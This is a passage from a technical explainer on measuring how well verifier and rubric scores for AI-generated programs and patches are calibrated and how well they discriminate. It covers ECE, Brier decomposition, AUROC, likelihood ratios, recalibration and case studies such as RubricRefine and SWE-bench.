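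Reporting the accuracy at each score with its own margin of error is more useful. In the 100-output example, 45 correct out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%, provided the outputs are independent. For the outputs that scored 0.7, the interval is 33% to 67%, which is some evidence that 0.7 is too high. For those that scored 0.3, the interval is 8% to 42%, which includes 30%, so the apparent overconfidence could easily be chance.

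### Many outputs from few tasks

Outputs for the same task are rarely independent. If a task's documentation is misleading, several drafts may contain the same mistake, and the verifier may miss it every time.

Suppose the 50 top-scored outputs came from ten tasks, five from each. All five were correct in nine of the tasks and wrong in the tenth. The observed accuracy is still 90%, but the researchers have in effect seen nine successes in ten trials, so the 95% interval widens from 79–96% to 60–98%.

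For Gemma-4-26B, LeVine and colleagues pooled 580 scored programs from ten trials on their 48-task version of M3ToolEval, or about twelve programs per task. If the outcomes for programs on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 580 programs would provide roughly as much information as 89 independent ones. LeVine and colleagues keep all the programs for one task in the same split of the data, which prevents near-copies from leaking between splits but doesn't make the programs independent.

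A better interval comes from resampling whole tasks:

1. Draw 48 tasks at random from the 48, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the scored outputs for each task drawn, including them twice if the task came up twice.
3. Compute the accuracy at each score.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With very few tasks, even this interval is rough. It also works better for the accuracy at each score than for ECE, because resampling adds noise, which pushes ECE up further.

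### Reliability diagrams without chosen bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a diagram that lets the data determine the bins. Their method assumes that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Where the observed accuracy falls, the method merges neighboring scores until the decline disappears.

For example, suppose 5 of 10 programs that score 6 work, 8 of 10 that score 7 work, and 12 of 20 that score 8 work. Accuracy drops from 80% to 60% between 7 and 8, so the method combines those two scores and gives both an accuracy of 20/30, or 67%. The score of 6 keeps its accuracy of 50%. Statisticians call this method isotonic regression, and the merging procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

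In the Niamey data, the method put all rain forecasts between about 17% and 38% from a leading European forecasting system into one group, without anyone having to set those limits. It rained on 12.5% of the days with these forecasts.

Dimitriadis and colleagues add two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band around the diagonal shows how far the estimated curve could deviate by chance if the score were perfectly calibrated. A confidence band around the estimated curve shows where the true curve may lie. Both assume that cases are independent or at least exchangeable, so data with several programs per task would again need resampling by task.

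The assumption that accuracy never falls as the score rises helps with small samples, but it can be misleading when the question is whether higher scores go with higher accuracy. If accuracy fell as a verifier's score rose, as with the Qwen3.5 token probabilities, the method would merge the scores into a nearly flat line. The diagram would show the score as uninformative but hide the reversal. Plotting the raw accuracy at each score alongside the curve avoids this.

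### Recalibration

If a score is consistently too high or too low, researchers can replace it with a better estimate of the success rate. To do this, they need a set of scored outputs whose correctness they know.

Isotonic regression can also do this. In the 100-output example, accuracy already rises with the score, so the method merges no scores and replaces 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

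Platt scaling instead fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

new score = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* × old score + *b*))).

In the example, the best fit has *a* = 5.25 and *b* = −3.34, which gives new scores of 0.87, 0.58 and 0.15. These do not match the observed rates exactly because the curve cannot pass through all three points. With little data this can help, because fitting two numbers is less likely to fit chance variation in the sample than fitting a separate value for each score.

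After isotonic recalibration, ECE on the same 100 outputs is zero and the Brier score falls from 0.171 to 0.152. The zero is guaranteed because the new scores are the observed accuracies, so a fair test uses new outputs, preferably from new tasks. On another 100 outputs from the same source, ECE would average about 0.075 even if nothing had changed, because both samples contain chance variation. Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. A map fitted to one model's first drafts may not suit another model's drafts.

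The labels also determine what the new score predicts. Hong and colleagues recalibrate rubric scores for essays, summaries and other texts because a language model may be stricter or more lenient than human raters. They fit the adjustment on 200 examples with human scores, then keep it fixed. On one essay dataset, their full method with GPT-4o reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71 with human raters, compared with 0.44 when the model simply gave a score. Their method also changes how the model applies the rubric, so the improvement cannot be credited to recalibration alone. The recalibrated score predicts the score a human rater would give. For a program, recalibration needs labels that show whether the program worked, and the new score will reproduce any errors in those labels.

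Recalibration cannot distinguish outputs that have the same score. In the example, the five broken programs and 45 working ones at the top now all score 0.9. If recalibration preserves the order of the scores, the highest-scoring of several drafts also stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes the same limit for temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence with a single number and leaves its accuracy unchanged.

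Recalibration does change decisions that depend on a threshold. A rule to run any program with at least a 95% chance of success would accept 50 programs on the raw scores and none after recalibration. This is the main practical benefit, because five of those 50 would have failed.

Recalibration can do little when scores hardly vary. For this reason, Qi and colleagues did not apply Platt scaling to GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities, almost all of which were above 0.999.

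A recalibrated score can also be right on average but wrong for each kind of task. The 45 successes out of 50 might be 25 out of 25 decoding programs and 20 out of 25 travel plans. A score of 0.9 is then too low for decoding and too high for travel. Fitting a separate map for each kind of task would correct this, but each fit would include only 25 top-scored outputs.

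## Discrimination and informativeness: what calibration leaves out

A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but that forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the long-run frequency is always a reliable forecast, though few people would call it informative. Similarly, if 85% of programs work, a verifier can score every one 0.85 and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which ones work.

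A score is informative if P(correct | score = *s*), the probability that an output with score *s* is correct, varies with *s*. It is monotone if this probability never falls as the score rises. It discriminates if correct outputs tend to score higher than incorrect ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of incorrect outputs accepted as the score needed for acceptance is lowered.

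Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that a score is monotone exactly when its ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. A concave curve from the bottom-left corner of the plot to the top-right cannot fall below the diagonal, so a monotone score has an AUROC of at least 0.5, and more than 0.5 if it is also informative.

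Even when AUROC is high, a higher score can have a lower success rate. Gneiting and Vogel give a toy data set of twelve cases with seven different values. Its AUROC works out to 0.78, but the only case with the second-lowest value is a success and both cases with the next value up are failures. With so few cases, the drop could easily be chance. Still, someone who prefers a program that scores 7 to one that scores 6 needs evidence about those two scores, which AUROC doesn't provide.

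A score can be informative even when its AUROC is at chance. Suppose 50 working programs all score 5, while 25 broken ones score 2 and 25 score 8. The AUROC is 0.5, yet a user could identify every broken program from its score. An AUROC well below 0.5 is also a sign that a score is informative, since a user could reverse the ranking. The Qwen3.5 token probabilities that Qi and colleagues measured had AUROCs well below 0.5 on some data.

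A perfectly calibrated score is informative whenever it takes more than one value, because accuracy at each score equals that score and so must rise with it. A verifier that gives every output the same score can also be perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### Three extreme verifiers

Suppose again that 85% of programs work. The table compares three verifiers that nobody would build.

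| What the verifier does | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every program 0.85 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1275 |
| Gives every program 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Gives working programs 0.5 and broken ones 0 | 0.425 | 1 | 0.2125 |

Only the verifier with the worst ECE gives working and broken programs different scores. After checking a few of its scores against results, a user would run everything that scored 0.5, reject everything that scored 0, and make no mistakes. The constant scores would not help the user tell programs apart, however many of them were checked.

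ECE alone therefore does not measure informativeness. A constant score can have an ECE of 0, and so can a perfect verifier that gives 1 to every working program and 0 to every broken one. Even when scores vary, a low ECE does not guarantee that they are informative. If half the programs score 0.8, half score 0.9, and 85% of each half work, ECE is only 0.05, but the score carries no information about which programs work.

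ECE is more useful when read alongside the base rate and the spread of the scores. If the scores carried no information, accuracy would equal the base rate at every score, and ECE would equal the average distance between the scores and the base rate. An ECE clearly below that distance means that accuracy varies with the score. In the 100-output example from the discussion of calibration, the base rate is 0.64, the scores' average distance from it is 0.27, and ECE is 0.13, so, leaving sampling error aside, the score must be informative.

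The Brier score also ranks the perfect separator last. Although the score is strictly proper, a better-informed verifier does not always score better than a worse-informed one. Bröcker notes that poor calibration can outweigh an advantage in information.

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to rate pairs of solutions to math and coding problems from 0 to 10. Like Kwok and colleagues, they called the scores better calibrated but measured discrimination. Their evidence of better calibration is that training widened the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers and made the ratings less variable.

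Their training reward favors slightly miscalibrated ratings. It converts a rating *v* into the probability 0.1 + 0.08*v* and rewards the verifier for getting that probability right. The best rating is 8.75 for a solution with an 80% chance of being correct, and 10 for any solution with a chance of 90% or more. Even if training worked perfectly, a user who divided the ratings by ten would read an 80% chance as 87.5%.

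### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy's partition of the Brier score separates the effects of calibration and informativeness. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives this partition from a standard result about variances in two steps.

Take all the outputs with score *s*, and let *a* be the share of them that are correct. Each correct output adds (1 − *s*)² to the Brier total and each incorrect one adds *s*², so the average for the group is

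*a*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *a*)*s*² = (*s* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The term (*s* − *a*)² is the squared gap between score and accuracy, and *a*(1 − *a*) is the variance of the outcomes within the group.

Now let *p* be the base rate, so that the variance of all the outcomes together is *p*(1 − *p*). This total is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them, which is the average of (*a* − *p*)². The average of *a*(1 − *a*) is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of (*a* − *p*)². Putting the two steps together gives

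Brier score = average of (*s* − *a*)² − average of (*a* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

or

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Despite its name, the reliability term is an error, so lower values are better. It is the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each score departs from the base rate. It is zero exactly when accuracy is the same at every score, which makes it a direct measure of informativeness. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the verifier has no effect on it.

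In the 100-output example, 50 outputs score 1.0, and 90% of them are correct; 30 score 0.7, and 50% of them are correct; and 20 score 0.3, and 20% of them are correct.

- Reliability is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.019.
- Resolution is 0.5 × 0.26² + 0.3 × 0.14² + 0.2 × 0.44² = 0.0784.
- Uncertainty is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304.

The Brier score is 0.019 − 0.0784 + 0.2304 = 0.171. A constant score of 0.64 would give a Brier score of 0.2304. Recalibration can reduce the verifier's Brier score by at most 0.019, to 0.152. Reducing it further would take a verifier that distinguishes the outputs better.

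Chance inflates resolution, as it does ECE. If a verifier assigned the three scores to these 100 outputs at random, resolution would still average about 0.005, far below the measured 0.0784.

According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have more resolution than reliability error, so that it beats the constant base-rate forecast. The example passes this test. The verifier that gives working programs 0.5 and broken ones 0 fails it, with a resolution of 0.1275 and a reliability error of 0.2125, even though its scores completely separate the two groups. The test therefore suits scores that people take at face value, but is too strict for scores they will recalibrate first.

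*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) measured these terms for Qwen2.5 models answering factual questions and math problems. It compared three signals of whether an answer was correct. The first was the model's stated confidence, chosen from five labels such as "fairly confident". The second was an estimate made by a probe, a small classifier, from the model's internal state before it answered. The third was how far ten sampled answers agreed. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly.

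| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but was the least informative signal. Agreement among samples had about twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, enough to give it a better Brier score. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 after calibration. Recalibrating a weak signal tends to have this effect because accuracy at each value of the signal is close to the base rate.

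Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that agreement would have the best ECE and stated confidence the worst. On the larger test set, where the signals covered different questions, the three ECEs ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, too close to rank. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and judged their own short answers, so the figures may not apply to verifiers that score programs. They do show that the contrast between ECE and resolution occurs in real measurements as well as invented ones.

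### AUROC, likelihood ratios and mutual information

Other measures of informativeness use the same counts but suit different purposes.

The 100-output example has 64 correct and 36 incorrect outputs, which makes 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. The correct output scores higher in 1,635 pairs, the two tie in 514, and the incorrect one scores higher in 155. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (1,635 + 257)/2,304, or 0.82. Gneiting and Vogel propose calling values from 0.75 to 0.85 "substantial".

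AUROC summarizes how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones overall. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score is divided by ten or recalibrated in a way that preserves the order and creates no ties. It also stays the same when the base rate changes, provided that the distribution of scores within each group, correct and incorrect, does not change. But it is an average over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect output, and it does not show how likely an output with a particular score is to be correct.

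The likelihood ratio measures how well a given score distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is the share of correct outputs that get the score divided by the share of incorrect outputs that get it.

| Score | Share of correct outputs | Share of incorrect outputs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45/64 = 70% | 5/36 = 14% | 5.06 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 15/64 = 23% | 15/36 = 42% | 0.56 | 50% |
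| 0.3 | 4/64 = 6% | 16/36 = 44% | 0.14 | 20% |

The ratio shows how much to revise an estimate after seeing the score. Before seeing it, the odds that an output is correct are 64 to 36, or 1.78. A top score multiplies these odds by 5.06, raising them to 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. A score of 0.7 multiplies the original odds by 0.56, so it is evidence that the output is wrong, even though 0.7 is above the base rate of 0.64.

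Likelihood ratios also help when the base rate changes. If only 30% of a weaker generator's programs worked, the odds that a program works would be 0.43 before scoring, and a top score would raise them to 2.17, or a 68% chance. This assumes that the verifier gives top scores to the same shares of working and broken programs as before, and a new generator could easily change those shares.

The likelihood ratio of the top score can matter more than AUROC for deciding whether to run a program. Suppose two verifiers each score 50 working and 50 broken programs as either high or low. The cautious verifier gives a high score to 20 working programs and no broken ones. The lenient verifier gives a high score to all 50 working programs and 30 broken ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.70 and a resolution of 0.0625. But all of the cautious verifier's high-scoring programs work, compared with 62.5% of the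 lenient verifier's. The lenient verifier is better for finding programs to discard, because every program it scores low is broken.

Mutual information measures how much the score reduces uncertainty about the outcome, in bits. If a share *p* of outputs is correct, the uncertainty before scoring is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit. In the example, the uncertainty before scoring is *H*(0.64) = 0.94 bits. After scoring, the average uncertainty is 0.5 × *H*(0.9) + 0.3 × *H*(0.5) + 0.2 × *H*(0.2) = 0.68 bits. The score therefore removes 0.26 bits, or 28% of the uncertainty that a perfect verifier would remove.

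The mutual information between the score and whether the program works is zero exactly when the score is uninformative, whether or not the score is monotone. In the example where working programs scored 5 and broken ones scored 2 or 8, it would be a full bit, although AUROC was no better than chance. Mutual information is useful for comparing verifiers on the same outputs, but it doesn't directly determine whether to run a program. Bröcker shows that any strictly proper scoring rule splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and with the logarithmic rule the resolution term is the mutual information.

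Bröcker's results also apply to simplified scores. A score computed from another cannot have more resolution than the original. RubricRefine's stopping rule uses only whether an output received the maximum score of 10. In the example, merging the scores of 0.7 and 0.3 leaves 50 outputs below the top score, 19 of them correct. Resolution falls from 0.0784 to 0.0676 and mutual information from 0.26 to 0.23 bits, so the distinction between the top score and the rest carries most of the information. The same may be true of verifiers whose lower scores are disorderly, such as Gemma-4-26B. LeVine and colleagues report that its scores are poorly calibrated in the middle of the scale but show a meaningful separation at 10.

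### Comparing outputs for the same task

Everything so far pools outputs from different tasks. Pooled measures reward a verifier for recognizing easy tasks, even if it ignores the programs.

Suppose half of a generator's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it solves the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. A verifier scores each program using only the task, giving 0.9 to every program for an easy task and 0.1 to every program for a hard one. It is perfectly calibrated. Easy tasks produce 90% of the correct programs, and hard tasks produce 90% of the incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect program, the correct one scores higher with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

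This verifier beats the one in the 100-output example on every measure in this section, with a resolution of 0.16 and 0.53 bits of information. But it gives the same score to every program written for the same task, so its within-task AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot help anyone choose between two drafts.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a less extreme version. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty and generated ten answers whose chance of being correct depended only on that difficulty. An estimator that used only the difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Even an estimator that gave a random 1 or 0, with the odds set by the difficulty, had an AUROC of 0.67.

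They also tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most gave stable results when the wording of a prompt or answer changed, but were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings. This suggests weak within-task discrimination but doesn't measure it, because the test checks only whether the confidence changes, not whether it is higher for the correct answer.

In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) measured what they call within-question discrimination. For each question, they took 30 samples, paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and counted how often the correct answer had the higher confidence. The measure gives the most weight to questions of medium difficulty, because 15 correct and 15 incorrect answers make 225 pairs, while 29 correct and one incorrect make only 29. Questions that a model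 always or never answers correctly contribute no pairs.

They averaged the results over nine models and four sets of reasoning questions. To find the most useful kind of confidence, they weighted each answer's vote by its confidence and measured how many fewer answers the weighted majority vote needed to match the accuracy of an unweighted one.

| How the model gave its confidence | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Reduction in answers needed |
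|---|---|---|---|
| A stated 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| A stated number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average probability of the response's tokens | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of a "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The method with the best ECE was the least useful for comparing answers to the same question. But the most useful method had the second-best ECE, so better ECE did not consistently go with lower usefulness. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculated ECE after applying temperature scaling to each method, so the differences are not just due to some methods having poorly scaled scores.

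The printed formula gives no credit for ties. Applied literally, it would put the stated 0 or 1, which ties so often, at a disadvantage. But the reductions in the last column do not depend on how ties are treated, and they rank the methods in the same order.

Pooling can also hide good within-task discrimination. Suppose a verifier always scores working programs above broken ones for the same task, but is stricter on some tasks than others. On a strict task, it gives a working program 0.4 and a broken one 0.3. On a lenient task, the scores are 0.9 and 0.8. Within-task AUROC is 1, but AUROC pooled over these four programs is 0.75, because the working program on the strict task scores below the broken one on the lenient task. RubricRefine writes a new rubric for each task, so its verifier's strictness could well vary between tasks.

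*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) gives a general result that helps distinguish the two effects. For verifiers, suppose the score is monotone within each task and correct and incorrect outputs have the same mix of tasks. Pooling can then only lower the curve compared with the average within-task curve. If a monotone score does better pooled than within tasks, the improvement must come from differences in difficulty between tasks.

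A task's difficulty is legitimate evidence when deciding whether to run a single program, and verifier scores that reflect it do better on a pooled measure. Only within-task discrimination helps in choosing among several programs for the same task.

### Changing calibration without changing the order

An experiment by Shum and colleagues shows how far calibration and discrimination can diverge in software engineering. Their verifier reads a trajectory, the full record of an agent's work on a programming issue. It is asked whether the agent resolved the issue, and its score is the probability that it answers YES rather than NO. Shum and colleagues trained several versions on the same amount of data but varied the ratio of successful to unsuccessful trajectories.

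They tested each version on trajectories from two coding agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Each agent attempted each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, producing 16,000 trajectories per agent. "Best of 32" is the share of problems solved by the highest-scoring attempt.

| Successful to unsuccessful | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUROC, Flash | AUROC, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
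|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

ECE more than quadrupled for both agents between the 2:1 and 1:8 ratios, while AUROC fell by only 0.027 for Flash and 0.017 for Max. The table gives no margins of error, so these small drops in AUROC could be due to chance, but the increase in ECE is much harder to attribute to chance.

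On Max trajectories, the verifier trained at 1:8 had an ECE of 0.541. Max solves about 67% of the problems in a single attempt, so approving everything with a constant score of 1.0 would give a better ECE, about 0.33. Yet the verifier scored a random successful trajectory higher than a random unsuccessful one 74% of the time.

A likely explanation is that the verifier learns the base rate of its training data along with the signs of success. At 1:8, the odds of success in training are 0.125. Flash solves about 52% of problems in one attempt, so its odds are about 1.07. If the verifier learned everything else perfectly, its odds for Flash would be too low by a factor of about 8.5. A trajectory with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.10, and one with a 90% chance would score 0.51. The trajectories would still be ranked in the same order, so AUROC would not change. Recalibration could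 correct such an error almost completely.

This explanation also fits the higher ECE for Max, whose true success rate is further from the rate in the training data. But it does not explain why ECE was lower at 1:4 than at 1:2 for both agents, so something else must also have varied between the training runs.

Changing the source of the training data could worsen calibration while improving discrimination. On Flash trajectories, a verifier trained only on the SWE-smith collection had an ECE of 0.033 and an AUROC of 0.781. One trained only on SWE-rebench had a worse ECE, 0.076, but a better AUROC, 0.814, and a better best-of-32 result, 61.2% compared with 58.4%. Selecting by calibration alone would have favored the verifier that was worse at finding successful attempts. Calibration still matters to Shum and colleagues because they also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, where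 its size affects what the agent learns.

Their AUROC is pooled over all 16,000 trajectories. Even if every problem had 16 successful and 16 unsuccessful attempts, only about one in 500 of the success-failure pairs would come from the same problem. The AUROC figures therefore mainly show that the verifier can separate successful from unsuccessful trajectories on different problems, and some of that may come from recognizing easy problems. The best-of-32 results measure how well the verifier chooses among attempts at the same problem. For Flash they stayed between 60.2% and 62.0% at every ratio, well above the 51.6% that the agent solves in one attempt, so this ability also survived the loss of calibration.

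## Do higher rubric scores go with higher rates of correctness?

Four studies from 2026 scored agents' work against rubrics and compared the scores with a separate record of what was correct. In all four, high-scoring outputs were correct more often than low-scoring ones, but the size of the difference varied, as did how steadily the success rate rose with the score. The studies cover different kinds of work and define "correct" differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

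### Programs from the RubricRefine loop

LeVine and colleagues measured calibration on programs that their own loop had produced for M3ToolEval.

| Model | Scored programs | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 240 | 0.796 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 0.764 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 580 | 0.795 | 0.165 |

With 240 programs, the margin of error on each AUROC is about ±0.06, even if the programs are independent, so these AUROCs are not evidence that the three verifiers differ in discrimination. Gemma's ECE is about 1.5 times that of the other two.

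The sample mixes first drafts with revisions. Only a third of GPT-4.1-mini's tasks end in the first round, so most 10s go to revised programs, while most lower scores go to first drafts. If revision improves programs, it accounts for some of the difference in success between 10s and lower scores.

LeVine and colleagues say that GPT-4.1-mini's top-scored programs are execution-ready "at the rate the score implies". A 10 counts as 1.0, which implies that every such program works. But in the loop's headline results, 86% of GPT-4.1-mini's final programs worked. If we again suppose that 90% of them scored 10, then between 84% and 96% of those that scored 10 worked. The lower figure applies if all the other programs worked, and the higher if they all failed. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives 83% to 94%. These are good success rates, but the score overstates them by 4 to 17 percentage points.

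LeVine and colleagues report that Gemma's verifier gave a 10 to 329 of the 580 programs, and that 87% of those worked. The 95% confidence interval is 83% to 90% if the programs are independent. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to about 78% to 93%.

LeVine and colleagues treat Gemma's top score as reliable, but it contributes 0.074 of the 0.165 ECE, because more than half the programs received it and only 87% of those succeeded, a gap of 0.13. That 87% is also close to the 85% success rate of the programs that the loop finally ran for Gemma. Nearly all of those programs had reached a 10, so the score did little to distinguish among them.

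A 10 is probably also more reliable on some tasks than on others. With GPT-4.1, the final programs worked 95% of the time on DNA sequences but only 75% on trade calculations. If 90% of the trade tasks ended with a 10, at most 83% of those 10s went to programs that worked. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the verifier's checks are less effective for arithmetic. With o3-mini, extra rounds of revision lowered success on the trade tasks.

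### Scores below the maximum

LeVine and colleagues describe the two GPT-4.1 models as reasonably well calibrated in every bin. For Gemma, higher scores between 0.5 and 0.8 did not consistently go with higher rates of correctness. In what they call the 0.6 bin, 60% of the programs worked, but in the 0.8 bin none did, although the scoring prompt's bands class the first group as having critical faults and the second as execution-ready.

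It is not certain which scores the two bins contain. LeVine and colleagues also place the 60% bin at 0.65, and by their formula a bin centered there holds programs that scored 7. The other bin might then hold 9s instead of 8s, but 8 and 9 both count as execution-ready under the prompt.

The number of programs that scored 0.8 also matters, because a small group could all fail by chance. The 251 programs below the top score contribute 0.091 to the ECE. If none of the programs that scored 0.8 worked, each one adds 0.8/580, so there can be at most about 66 of them, and there may be far fewer. If there were only three, there would be a 6% chance that all of them would fail even with a true success rate of 60%.

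An AUROC of 0.795 is compatible with this disorder. If 31% of the 251 lower-scoring programs worked, a score that recorded only whether a program got a 10 would have the same AUROC. The disorder doesn't affect the stopping rule, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the score to rank drafts. Gemma's verifier was also worse at telling working programs from failing ones on drafts that had not been through the loop, with an AUROC of 0.700.

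### Code patches and hidden tests

Raghavendra and colleagues had a much larger sample. An agent based on Qwen3-32B wrote 16 patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and 22.6% of the patches passed the hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 graded the patches.

The rubric score had an AUROC of 0.886. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0, while failing ones were spread widely, often around 0.4 to 0.5. Raghavendra and colleagues also report an area of 0.722 under the precision-recall curve, which shows the share of patches above a score cutoff that pass as the cutoff is lowered to include more of the passing patches. On average, 72% of the patches above the cutoff passed, far more than the 22.6% for random scores, but 28% still failed.

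Not all of the rubrics' four categories of criteria separated good patches from bad. Failing patches lost points for editing the wrong things, not meeting requirements in the description, and having runtime problems. They usually did well on "integrity", which includes not weakening existing tests. Criteria that almost every patch meets raise the scores of failing patches without helping to identify them.

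Correct patches also lost points. Raghavendra and colleagues scored the original human fixes, which all pass the tests, and the average was 0.82 with Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and between 0.67 and 0.87 with rubrics from other models. The criteria about which files to change were sometimes so strict about where an edit should go that the human fix didn't meet them. A score in the low 0.8s is therefore not strong evidence that a patch is wrong.

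The AUROC is pooled across problems, but the selection results compare only patches for the same problem. The table gives the share of problems solved by the chosen patch. The patch classifier is a language model that judges a patch without a rubric.

| Patch chosen from the 16 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By the patch classifier | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
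| By the hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The last row is the maximum any verifier could achieve, since none of the 16 patches passes on the remaining problems. Where at least one patch passed, the one with the highest rubric score passed 79% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 83% for Qwen3-Coder. This is good evidence that the rubric score helps distinguish passing patches from failing ones within the same task. Its advantage over the patch classifier is less certain, because the 54.2% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The Qwen3-32B agent produced no passing patch for nearly half the problems, so on those the highest-scoring patch was wrong whatever its score.

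Some of the disagreements between rubrics and tests may come from flaws in the tests. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches from a subset of 100 problems that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. They had GPT-5 classify the reasons for the low scores, using the tests and the human fix as a reference. It classed 54% as substantive, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as of little use, for instance because the rubric required one particular fix or counted the same fault twice.

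In one example, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure with a smaller plot inset in it. The patch stopped the crash by returning a box of zero size for the inset. It passed the tests, but the layout code then ignored the inset, so the saved figure no longer placed it correctly. The rubric required the inset to keep its size and position, which the tests did not check. However, the rubric also required the fix to set a particular attribute before a particular call, which would count against a working patch that fixed the problem differently.

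The 54% is only a rough estimate of how often the rubrics were right. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own judgments, and no human checked the classification.

### When few outputs are correct

In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much harder work. They gave agents raw measurements from tumors and other tissue and asked 24 scientific questions, such as which gene programs mark the parts of a tumor most closely related to its metastases. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected conclusion in a fixed vocabulary. The benchmark's developers also wrote a rubric for each question, listing the decisions a sound analysis has to get right.

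Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 792 completed runs against these rubrics. Unlike RubricRefine's verifier, they had access to everything the agent had done, including its results.

Only 47 of the runs, or 5.9%, gave the correct answer. Correct runs had an average rubric score of 72.2%, compared with 45.8% for incorrect runs. The AUROC was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.88. The correlation between score and correctness was only 0.24, but correlation tends to be low when one outcome is rare, even if the score separates the two groups fairly well.

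In the top tenth of scores, 34.2% of runs were correct. A score in that range multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about eight, but about two-thirds of those runs were still wrong. Diks and colleagues found no steady rise in the success rate across the middle of the scale. This is limited evidence of disorder because few correct runs fell there. The top tenth accounts for more than half of the correct runs, which leaves about 20 for the rest of the scale, or roughly two in each tenth. With so few, a difference of one or two runs would be enough to change which tenth has the higher success rate.

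Diks and colleagues compared runs on the same question to check whether the scores merely reflected the questions' difficulty. The scores had a correlation of 0.34 (interval 0.15 to 0.51) with what the researchers call the replicate pass rate, which is a model's pass rate across all its attempts at the question. Because this rate is the same for all of a model's attempts, the correlation does not show that the judges could pick out the successful attempt among several by the same model.

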